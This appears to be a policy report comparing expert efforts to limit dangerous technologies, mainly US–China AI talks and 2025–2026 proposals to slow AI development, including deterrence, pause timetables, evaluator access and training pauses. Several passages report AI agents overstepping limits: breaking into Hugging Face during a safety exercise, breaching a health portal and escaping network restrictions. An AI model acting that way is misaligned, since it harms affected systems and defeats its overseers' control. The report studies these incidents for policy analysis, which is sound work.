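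Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence". The Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

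Those omissions matter because a warning has to pass through several organisations. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers. The company first has to notice the incident and realise that its agent is responsible. It then has to tell the American government, whose officials must decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Somebody in Beijing has to take the call and understand the technical details, and the Chinese government has to believe that the attack was an accident.

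VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. People involved in the Chinese negotiations had similar concerns. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed questions for the November talks, including what counts as a severe loss of control, how quickly a government must report one, and what should happen if it doesn't.

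On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He was speaking to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, one of the organisers of the unofficial talks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". That would cover far more than the nuclear statement of 2024, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included it. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI should always remain under human control but did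 not mention military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still had to decide which operations were major and how much human participation was enough. For example, a commander might have to approve every strike or only the campaign as a whole.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

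The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the dialogue's next session would be on 27 November. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described it as due that month. It is unclear whether the two sides met on that date, so the dialogue's only confirmed session is the one Bessent and He held in September. The main results of 2026 were therefore an agreement to set up an incident channel and an unwritten understanding about military AI, which the two governments described differently.

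### Experts, incidents and leaders

The incidents of summer 2026 probably explain the incident channel better than the Track Two talks do. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. By September, officials could see from these incidents, without the private talks, that an American system might get into Chinese computers. Triolo thought unauthorised access of this kind was a likely trigger for a notification.

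But Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks in May, before those incidents. Chow links the growing concern in both capitals to Anthropic's release in April of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The release would also explain why the two governments acted in 2026 even though experts had been discussing the risks since about 2019.

The leaders had political reasons too. James Chen, a Taiwanese scholar, said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump "desperately needed a win" in Shenzhen after his party's losses in the midterm elections, and that the meeting raised Xi's international standing. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Two months later, after a series of technology outages in the US had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, he announced joint guardrails. The private talks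 had been going on the whole time, so they do not easily explain the sudden change.

Their influence on Washington may also have weakened. Some participants told NPR that the Trump administration was less engaged with the dialogues than its predecessors. Beran said the National Committee was working out how to use whatever the two presidents said in September as an opening to discuss AI issues, which suggests that the experts were following the leaders' agenda.

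There is a little more evidence of influence on the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian consulted central participants in Track Two talks as well as people involved in the official negotiations. Specialists can help answer the questions it listed for November, because a diplomat cannot define a loss of control without knowing how AI agents behave. If the governments adopt a definition that first appeared in an unofficial paper, the experts will have a stronger claim to influence. So far, their most plausible contribution is that each government can call on people who already know the other side's views.

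### The doubts of former negotiators

Kimmel asked two groups of experts to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue on AI safety. One group had taken part in official US–China talks under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was involved in Track Two talks on AI safety. Both groups generally thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track Two participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic.

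Kimmel does not say how many people answered, so the poll is only a rough guide. The Track Two participants may know more about what Chinese specialists will now accept. They may also have grown optimistic because the Chinese experts they meet are the ones most willing to talk. The former officials had seen agreements fail after the experts went home.

Their pessimism fits a long record of China limiting contact during disputes. China pulled back from contacts after NATO bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. In 2022, after Pelosi visited Taiwan, it suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on the two countries' crisis hotline, but the Chinese military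 did not connect the call.

Calls on an AI channel might also go unanswered, but the incentives are somewhat different. In an AI accident, the country receiving the call would want the information, since it might need to protect its banks or hospitals. The country making the call would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a system, and might prefer to wait. A failure to call could therefore be a bigger problem than a failure to answer. Kahn also questions whether a warning would help much if an AI system had already copied itself to servers around the world.

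Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that restraint on AI is a way to contain China. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, and an agreement to stop at the present level would preserve the American lead. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position. A call by American AI companies in September for a global agreement to slow development was poorly received in China.

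American critics fear that China would use long negotiations to delay any change while conceding very little. They point to 2015, when both governments promised not to support hacking to steal commercial secrets "with the intent" of helping their own companies. The promise was short-lived, and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The critics also warn that the two governments may use the same words to mean different things. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that it is safe for its users or that it does not depend on foreign technology.

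Kimmel accepts much of this but recommends starting with dangers that threaten both countries, such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. A working group could begin by exchanging information that neither country would lose much by sharing. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official, gave a more hard-headed reason for talks, which is that they show Washington where China is going with AI. This may reassure American sceptics, but she added that talks also help the United States understand Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them, as Chinese officials already suspect. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economic dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, was more cautious, saying that unofficial talks can buy time and prepare for new contacts, but need some support from both governments and cannot replace leadership.

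Kimmel would also keep chip disputes out of the safety talks and leave them to the economic negotiators. That will be difficult because the two governments are preparing the AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to United Daily News. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

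## Proposals by AI researchers and executives to slow development, 2025–2026

American and Chinese experts who meet in private rarely publish what they discuss, but other people who want to slow AI have published their plans in full. Three co-authors set out a theory of deterrence in March 2025. In July 2026, the staff of a small non-profit published a timetable running to 2040. Twenty-two researchers warned in September 2026 about AI systems that do AI research. None of the writers has said that their text came from a regular group like the Cambridge seminar, where Schelling could try out draft chapters on future officials. Employees and executives of AI companies also made appeals and promises, mostly about letting outsiders watch their work.

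### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The three men thought that the first country to obtain it might dominate all the others, and that rivals would sabotage the project to prevent this. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and said the leading AI powers were already in it.

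A rival government would start by spying on the project. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by hacking the computers or damaging their power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

MAIM restrains a government only if its rivals can see the project in time, can stop it, and seem willing to try. Doubts about these conditions compound. To use invented numbers, suppose a government thinks its rivals have a 70 per cent chance of noticing its project in time, a 60 per cent chance of then deciding to attack, and a 50 per cent chance of succeeding if they do. The chance that they stop the project is only 21 per cent. If each figure were 90 per cent, it would be 73 per cent. A government that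 expected to dominate the world might well accept a 21 per cent risk, but would think much harder about a 73 per cent risk.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubted that rivals would see enough of each other's AI development. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't detect a better training method, so a government could miss the decisive advance or attack over a false alarm. Defenders of MAIM answer that AI companies have poor security and that foreign spies can learn a great deal from inside them. That is plausible, but a spy still has to know what to look for. Hendrycks and his co-authors were most worried about AI that improves itself without human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that this signal would come too late and that states would need clearer, earlier red lines.

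Sabotage may also achieve less than the theory requires. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, pointed out that a country could spread out its computers or protect them. A bomb would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, or what the researchers know. A rival might therefore delay the project by only a few months and have to attack again, with a greater risk of war each time.

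The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weakest on whether a government would be willing to attack. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a government would have to attack another nuclear power first, because of a forecast about its AI software. Schelling's group had worried about incentives to attack first. A data centre close to producing superintelligence resembles the vulnerable missiles in their theory, so its owner would have good reason to hurry or to hide the work.

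Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued in part that deterrence can be useful without being reliable, and that the alternatives have problems too. This is a fair defence of having a threat available, but it doesn't show that the threat has made anybody hold back. American companies went on training more capable models throughout 2025 and 2026, and Wang moved to Meta to lead its AI development. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged any of these models.

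RAND has since published a long study that does not depend on any single theory. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), RAND recommends that the United States invest now in keeping its options open, partly by developing ways to observe foreign AI systems and verify agreements it might later want. This is sensible under uncertainty, but it postpones deciding whether to slow AI development.

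### Plan A and its timetable

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in 2025 in which unchecked AI development ends in disaster. Its staff then spent most of a year on a scenario with a better ending. The group's *AI 2040* calls this second scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which companies would otherwise have built in 2030, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group does not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether.

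The plan begins with each country publicly declaring its AI computing infrastructure, after which the whole world stops training new models for a time, according to *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the scenario. Kimmel dates both steps to 2029 at the latest. Companies can still run existing models during the pause. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that the two countries enforce together. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who produced an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report a further pause in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached the level of the best human experts.

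Inspectors would have to distinguish training a model from inference, which is running the model to answer questions. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering a customer's question takes far fewer. Inspectors could therefore limit or monitor the connections between machines. But the distinction is becoming less clear, because much of training now consists of the model generating answers for a program to grade, which is itself inference.

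Hidden chips are another difficulty. Suppose a country owns ten million AI chips and conceals 2 per cent of them, or 200,000. If training a leading model takes three months on a million chips, it would take 15 months on the hidden ones. If researchers then found a method that needed only a fifth of the computing power, it would take three months. A country's declaring 98 per cent of its chips therefore gives less protection as methods improve, which is one reason the AI Futures Project rejects a permanent halt. It also expects any such agreement to collapse eventually and the race to resume, perhaps in worse political conditions.

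*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by MIRI researchers, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous research as well as the scale of training until development can continue safely. Plan A would instead make research at the leading training centres public, including model designs and safety methods. Publication would help scientists find dangers and help the two countries check on each other. It would also let a secret project learn how to train a model with fewer chips, the risk MIRI's restrictions are meant to reduce.

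The agreement would also have to survive a government changing its mind. Under Plan A, each country could use switches it controlled to disable computing centres that the other had built since the deal. Alternatively, the two could put new centres in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. The consultants of 1946 proposed spreading atomic plants around the world for a similar reason, although they hoped only to give other countries time to respond.

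Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as basically an arms control deal, an old and simple idea that the team has tried to work out in detail. That detail is the plan's main advantage over most calls for a pause, because critics can identify the step they think would fail. Kimmel thinks it would fail near the beginning, because China may see such a deal as containment and is reluctant to be open about its capabilities. Semafor reports that people who want faster AI progress reject the premise that superintelligence would destroy humanity. Kokotajlo himself doubts that researchers would solve the safety problems in the time the plan allows. The governments have so far agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, but neither has agreed to declare its computing power or pause training.

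### The 22 authors and the intelligence explosion

On 28 September 2026 the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Eric Horvitz, who had organised the 2009 Asilomar panel; and academics such as the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Stan (2026) states in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

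The paper describes an intelligence explosion in which years of progress would take months or less. Only a few thousand people now do research at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues argue that once AI matches expert researchers, a single company could run enough copies to do the work of millions of them, and that these copies would help build better successors.

Whether progress would then accelerate depends on how fast research gets harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation of AI doubles the research a company can do, and that each new generation takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. If the first generation took 12 months, the next would take 9, then a little under 7, then about 5. If each generation instead took three times as much research as the last, the times would lengthen to 18 months and then 27. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável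 nos próximos anos* (2026) reports an estimate that training a large model takes three months or more. In the faster case, training time would begin to limit progress at the sixth generation, unless the AI researchers also found a quicker way to train.

Chan and colleagues make a more careful estimate from historical data about AI progress. If nothing obstructs it, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so a year's work would take roughly five weeks. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) explains that the year and a half would begin after AI had fully automated the research.

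Their most striking evidence came from Anthropic. AI wrote a few per cent of the code the company accepted in January 2025 and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. They also cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. The trend is important, but code is only one part of research, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work AI had led. The figures also show how difficult it would be to apply MAIM, because a foreign government would have had to decide which month between March and August justified an attack.

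The authors say that shortages of computing power, diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate might prevent an intelligence explosion (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). They argue for acting early because governments may have no time to respond if one begins.

They do not ask companies to stop now. They first want governments to see what is happening, through compulsory reports on how much research AI is doing and independent auditors based inside the companies, like the inspectors stationed permanently at American nuclear plants. They also want governments to develop ways of slowing an intelligence explosion, possibly including a limit on how much models may improve in a given period, arrangements for data centres to halt particular projects, and tools for checking international agreements. Lastly, they want governments to prepare for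 emergencies such as mass unemployment or the loss of control over AI.

Two of these recommendations relate to MAIM. Chan and colleagues warn that even the prospect of a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict, and they ask governments to clarify how deterrence would apply, to prevent unexpected escalation. Hendrycks and his co-authors had hoped to use that risk of conflict as a source of restraint.

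A year earlier, in July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the same subject and published a report setting out two opposing views. Some observers thought that full automation of AI research was on its way, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found a similar division, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The interviewees disagreed about red lines, but almost all of them favoured more transparency. Transparency, which the 22 authors put first, was therefore the measure their colleagues were most likely to accept, and it is also the one that restricts companies least.

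### A letter, an essay and a one-page accord

Many employees of these companies had already said something similar. *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by staff of leading AI companies, had 1,134 signatories by 28 July 2026, 867 of them named. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories and OpenAI 330. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed, as did Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead OpenAI's research. Some signatories therefore had the authority to slow their own companies, but signing did not oblige them to do so.

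Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first step he proposed was to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies with nearly the same access as employees. According to the news agency ANI, he also called for companies to coordinate their pace of development and for countries to cooperate, but he committed Anthropic only to the first step. Sam Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI that day. Only the other steps would have directly slowed development, and no company could take them alone.

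On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of voluntary checks. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor, and have its board review the results. Trump called this "self-policing". The government was considering making the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

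Two months later, the companies had yet to carry out most of these commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December they agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and to "aim" to hold the board reviews by then.

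The accord and the pledges by Amodei and Altman do not specify how capable a model may become or which results should stop a company from training one. By early December 2026, none of these initiatives had created a limit on AI development, and the companies had begun to carry out only the plan for outside evaluators.

### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun receiving employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research. The table compares the terms of the first detailed arrangement at each company, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat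 Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Offices, company laptops and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| What the company may ask to remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's design | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
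| What evaluators may say about removals | What kind of material is missing and whether they think its removal justified | How the removals affect their conclusions |

Apollo's researchers also cannot publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI connected the agreements with the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. One of the four organisations, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked much like contract work.

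The arrangement at Anthropic is stronger but also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said that six people could not audit a leading AI company. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The terms also let the company decide how to respond to a bad finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if they don't affect decisions about development.

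### Pauses after accidents

Companies did stop some work in 2026, but in response to incidents involving their own AI agents. OpenAI recounts in *Path to Astra* that it paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause followed another agent's escape from network restrictions on September 20.

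The August and September pauses were moratoria that, unlike the accord, interrupted development. But they were closer to emergency shutdowns after accidents than to limits that experts had designed in advance. The August pause came before Amodei's essay, and the September one came days after a new breach. The employees' letter may have made it easier for managers to stop, but the accidents alone are enough to explain the pauses. OpenAI also decided for itself how long to wait and which safeguards it needed before resuming.

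### Whose definition of safety

Many of the people proposing these measures work for companies that would have to follow them. Matias thinks Benjamin Wilson's history of Cold War advisers should make readers suspicious. He suggests that AI companies could stretch "safety" and "alignment" as the physicists in that history stretched "stability". A company that persuades governments to define safety as careful testing of ever more powerful models also persuades them that it should keep building such models.

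Matias adds that experts have the most influence when they discuss speculative harms rather than visible ones. He cites a review of Wilson's book by a naval officer, who attributes the physicists' unusual influence to how rarely nuclear weapons were used. Matias wonders whether well-funded AI scientists who warn of an apocalypse are trying to create something like the military-industrial complex, with secure jobs for themselves. He admits that his own case for independent evaluators is also partly financial, since it would fund people like them.

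The measures companies have accepted fit this charge fairly well. Evaluators and board reviews cost little compared with stopping a training run, and they may reassure customers and politicians. Even a speed limit could suit the leading companies if it kept competitors from catching up. The 22 authors warned of a related danger, that a government could use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite.

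The charge is less convincing as an explanation of why people give these warnings. Hinton had left Google, and several of the 22 authors are academics. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices. In lectures he gave in a personal capacity, he said that the industry should probably slow down now, and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Saying this does not obviously help OpenAI sell its products. Governments also no longer depend entirely on forecasts, as they did with nuclear war, because the attack on Hugging Face actually happened.

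Insiders can also reply that outsiders know too little to set useful limits and cannot stop a training run themselves. Much of the evidence about automated research comes from company records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. An outsider would need to see the company's systems during development to prevent another such problem.

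But this argument supports giving outsiders access, and it does not show that insiders should decide what counts as safe. Insiders do not always know what their systems are doing, either. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. The insiders' argument about control is stronger, because a chief executive can halt a training run the same afternoon, while a law may take years. The executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* already had that power. By December they had used it after accidents, but they had not agreed on a capability level at which they would all stop.

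## What the successful and unsuccessful cases have in common

In 1974 eleven biologists used a letter to persuade laboratories around the world to put off certain experiments. The AI executives of 2026 controlled their own laboratories but did not agree on a common limit. The table compares these two groups with the others. Evidence of influence counts as strong if an idea appears first in the group's papers and then in an official text or in researchers' behaviour, with no obvious other explanation. It counts as moderate if another plausible cause appeared at the same time, and as weak if it consists mainly of participants' claims or similar wording.

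| Group | Size and meetings | Framework | Proposal | Adopter | Evidence of influence | How long the limit lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy consultants, 1946 | Five people, almost daily for seven weeks | Safe and dangerous activities | International ownership of uranium and key plants | US government, with changes | Strong, on the American proposal | No limit |
| Cambridge seminar, from about 1960 | Several dozen people in overlapping groups; alternate Mondays | Stable deterrence | Weapons that survive attack; tacit restraint | Kennedy administration, in part | Strong on officials' thinking, weak on weapons | No limit of its own |
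| Pugwash and the Doty group, 1964–72 | Large conferences and a small standing group | Defences provoke more missiles | Limits on missile defence | United States and Soviet Union | Moderate | 30 years |
| Geneva experts, 1958 | Eight countries, one summer | Seismic detection thresholds | 160–170 control posts on land | No government | Weak | No limit; the 1963 treaty did without the posts |
| Soviet Academy and NRDC, 1986 | Two small teams over several years | Monitoring close to test sites | Foreign seismometers at test sites | Soviet government | Moderate on monitors, weak on testing | The Soviet pause, already under way, ended in 1987 |
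| Berg committee and Asilomar, 1973–76 | Eleven signatories; a lasting core | Containment matched to risk | A pause, then graded precautions | Researchers, then NIH | Strong | Pause of seven months; rules eased from 1978 |
| Heritable editing group, 2015 | Eighteen authors; one meeting, then summits | Safety and consensus first | No edited babies for now | Scientific academies, in weaker form | Moderate | Under four years to the first known breach |
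| Mirror-life group, 2024 | 38 researchers; repeated conferences | Why containment would fail | No mirror organisms | Some funders; US government | Strong | Still holding, but nobody is known to have tested it |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023–26 | Nineteen signatories at first; five meetings | Red lines and safety cases | Bans on dangerous abilities | No government | Weak | No binding limit |
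| US–China private talks, since about 2019 | Many small dialogues, no common timetable | Shared terms for military AI | Human control of nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi | Weak | Since 2024, with no means of checking |
| AI researchers and executives, 2025–26 | From three co-authors to 1,134 signatories | Deterrence by sabotage; intelligence explosion | Slower development; outside evaluators | Some companies, for evaluators only | Moderate, on evaluators | No agreed limit |

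Frequent meetings did not guarantee a limit, since the consultants of 1946 met more often than any other group and got none. A lasting core of members seems to have helped more, because somebody had to turn the first warning into rules that a laboratory could follow. Berg's colleagues did this, but nobody did after the 2015 gene editing summit, and its conditions stayed vague.

### Thinking, rules and danger

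A group can change how officials think without obtaining a rule, and even a rule may do little to reduce the danger. The consultants of 1946 changed American thinking, but no country gave anything up. Biden and Xi's statement of 2024 was a rule, or at least a promise, but it had no visible effect on either country's forces. The ABM Treaty did more by limiting missile defences for thirty years, but the number of warheads aimed at the undefended cities kept rising.

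Officials can also accept a rule without accepting the reasoning behind it, as Nixon did in 1972. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) helps explain this by linking what people want from arms control to what they think causes war. People who blame influence groups want disarmament, those who blame weapons want stability, and those who blame particular actors want an advantage over them. Nobody has settled which view is right, so the agreements that succeeded served several aims at once. Maurer's example is the ABM Treaty. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the experts convinced the person who signed.

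The danger can fall before any government makes a rule. Some researchers gave up plans for mirror cells well before the American policy of July 2026. But it is much easier to tell whether people followed a rule than whether the danger fell, so compliance is the more practical test of the eight conditions for success.

### Uncertainty and access

Experts seem to get a better hearing for a framework when leaders are undecided. NIH had no policy on recombinant DNA for Berg's committee to displace, and in 1946 Truman's government did not know what it wanted, while Stalin did. But a group can obtain a rule even when a leader has already made up his mind, as Gorbachev had before the seismologists arrived. Uncertainty about the technical evidence can also work against a limit. When new data upset the Geneva experts' figures in 1959, opponents of a test ban gained a stronger argument.

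Access to someone who could impose a rule seems necessary, because no group obtained a rule without it. The 1974 moratorium is only a partial exception, since the letter reached the biologists who would have done the experiments. But access hardly predicts success, because unsuccessful groups have had it too. The consultants of 1946 worked for the State Department, the AI dialogues have presented their statements to senior Chinese officials, and the executives who signed *Pacing the Frontier* run the companies. Access can also disappear, as Oppenheimer's did when Baruch took over.

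### Agreement and counterparts

An expert group can succeed without full agreement. The arms controllers argued for a decade about what stability meant, and one of their best-known editors wanted missile defences, yet they have a good claim to credit for the content of the ABM Treaty. Agreement does not guarantee success either, since the consultants of 1946 were unanimous and failed. Disagreement did more harm when it concerned the measure itself, as it did among the seismologists of 1959.

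Vermeer, whose RAND study compares AI with four older technologies, attributes the different results of the two gene moratoria partly to the people, questions and money involved. The recombinant DNA researchers were a small community and kept to technical safety questions, on which they could agree. Heritable editing raised ethical questions, involved more people and attracted more money. The recombinant DNA researchers reached agreement by leaving out questions that mattered, and critics of Asilomar complained about this narrowness.

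Vermeer's history of encryption adds a case in which agreement lapsed. In the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to restrict academic research on codes, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began talks with universities, which led to an agreement on a limited security review. For most of the next two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions and restricted the export of strong ones. Then banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption, and companies felt that officials had shut them out of the decisions. In 1996 a report from the National Academies, an expert body, helped to end the limits by concluding that wider use would do more good than harm. Within a few years the government had dismantled most of the controls. Agreement on the specific measure helps, but somebody has to keep renewing it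 as new groups start to use the technology.

A counterpart group helped in Moscow before 1972 and again in 1986, and European biologists filled that role for recombinant DNA. The consultants of 1946 had no counterparts. But counterparts can agree without binding their governments. According to Vermeer, five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus there, but the Soviet state later used genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme. AI scientists have had counterparts in Beijing since 2023, but there is still no rule. A counterpart group is helpful for a limit between rivals, and it may be necessary if the limit depends on an unfamiliar idea. It was irrelevant to NIH's rules for its own grantees.

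### Verification and the cost of restraint

The nuclear treaties limited only what each side could check, such as large radars and tests in the air, and left out the warheads inside a missile and explosions underground. This suggests that verification is necessary, but *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) finds a more mixed record in its survey of attempts to limit weapons since ancient times. The survey, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes several agreements that had no formal system of inspection, among them the 1925 protocol against poison gas. In CNAS's account, a state needs some way of seeing what its rival does, and fear of retaliation matters more than a treaty's legal status.

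The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments had no inspectors, but a laboratory that cheated would have gained only a few months' lead. Verification therefore seems necessary when a rival could gain a decisive advantage by cheating in secret, and helpful but not essential in other cases.

Having to give up little comes closest to being a necessary condition in every case. CNAS compares a weapon's military value with how horrible it seems, and finds that military value usually determines whether a ban succeeds. Many successful bans cover weapons that armies hardly need or can replace. For example, states have banned lasers that blind permanently, but soldiers may still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. The cases in the table show a similar pattern. The 1963 test ban still allowed underground testing, hardly anyone needed a mirror cell, and the 2024 nuclear statement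 required almost nothing. By contrast, the failed 1946 plan would have required two governments to give up the bomb.

Realists can fairly claim this as their best evidence. But how much a government sacrifices by accepting a limit depends partly on what it believes about the technology, and experts can change those beliefs. Moscow, for example, gave up much less by forgoing missile defence if the defence would not have worked anyway. States also sometimes forgo weapons that are useful. CNAS points out that even the threat of poison gas makes an enemy fight in masks, which restrict vision and spoil aim, yet most states have refrained from using it.

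### Shocks and bottlenecks

A triggering event helps, mainly with timing, but is not necessary. Berg's committee and the mirror-life group succeeded without any accident, while Hiroshima, the greatest shock, produced no limit on the bomb. Smaller shocks have led to action, but mostly against the specific thing that had just happened. Fallout led to a treaty that moved tests underground, He Jiankui's experiment led China to make implanting edited embryos a crime, and the escapes of AI agents led to training pauses and probably to the planned incident channel.

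A few people could enforce a limit without persuading everyone when they controlled a bottleneck, something the work could not proceed without. NIH and the funders of mirror biology controlled grants, while the critics of embryo editing had to rely on national laws. The consultants of 1946 wanted to create a bottleneck by giving one authority the world's uranium, but nobody had the power to hand it over. The ABM Treaty did not need a bottleneck because only two countries had to agree, and CNAS finds that limits are more feasible when few states are involved. A bottleneck therefore helps but is not necessary, and it matters most to a group that has no treaty or law behind it.

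### What the comparison cannot show

Famous cases make expert groups look more effective than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups try to limit a technology and 20 succeed, and that historians write about 15 of the successes but only 10 of the failures. Their readers would know of 25 groups, 15 of which succeeded, and would estimate a success rate of 60 per cent when the true rate is 20 per cent.

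The same distortion could affect the conditions. If nine in ten groups have friends in government and those friends make no difference, about nine in ten successful groups will still have them. Detecting this requires comparing the successful groups with failed ones, many of which are hard to find.

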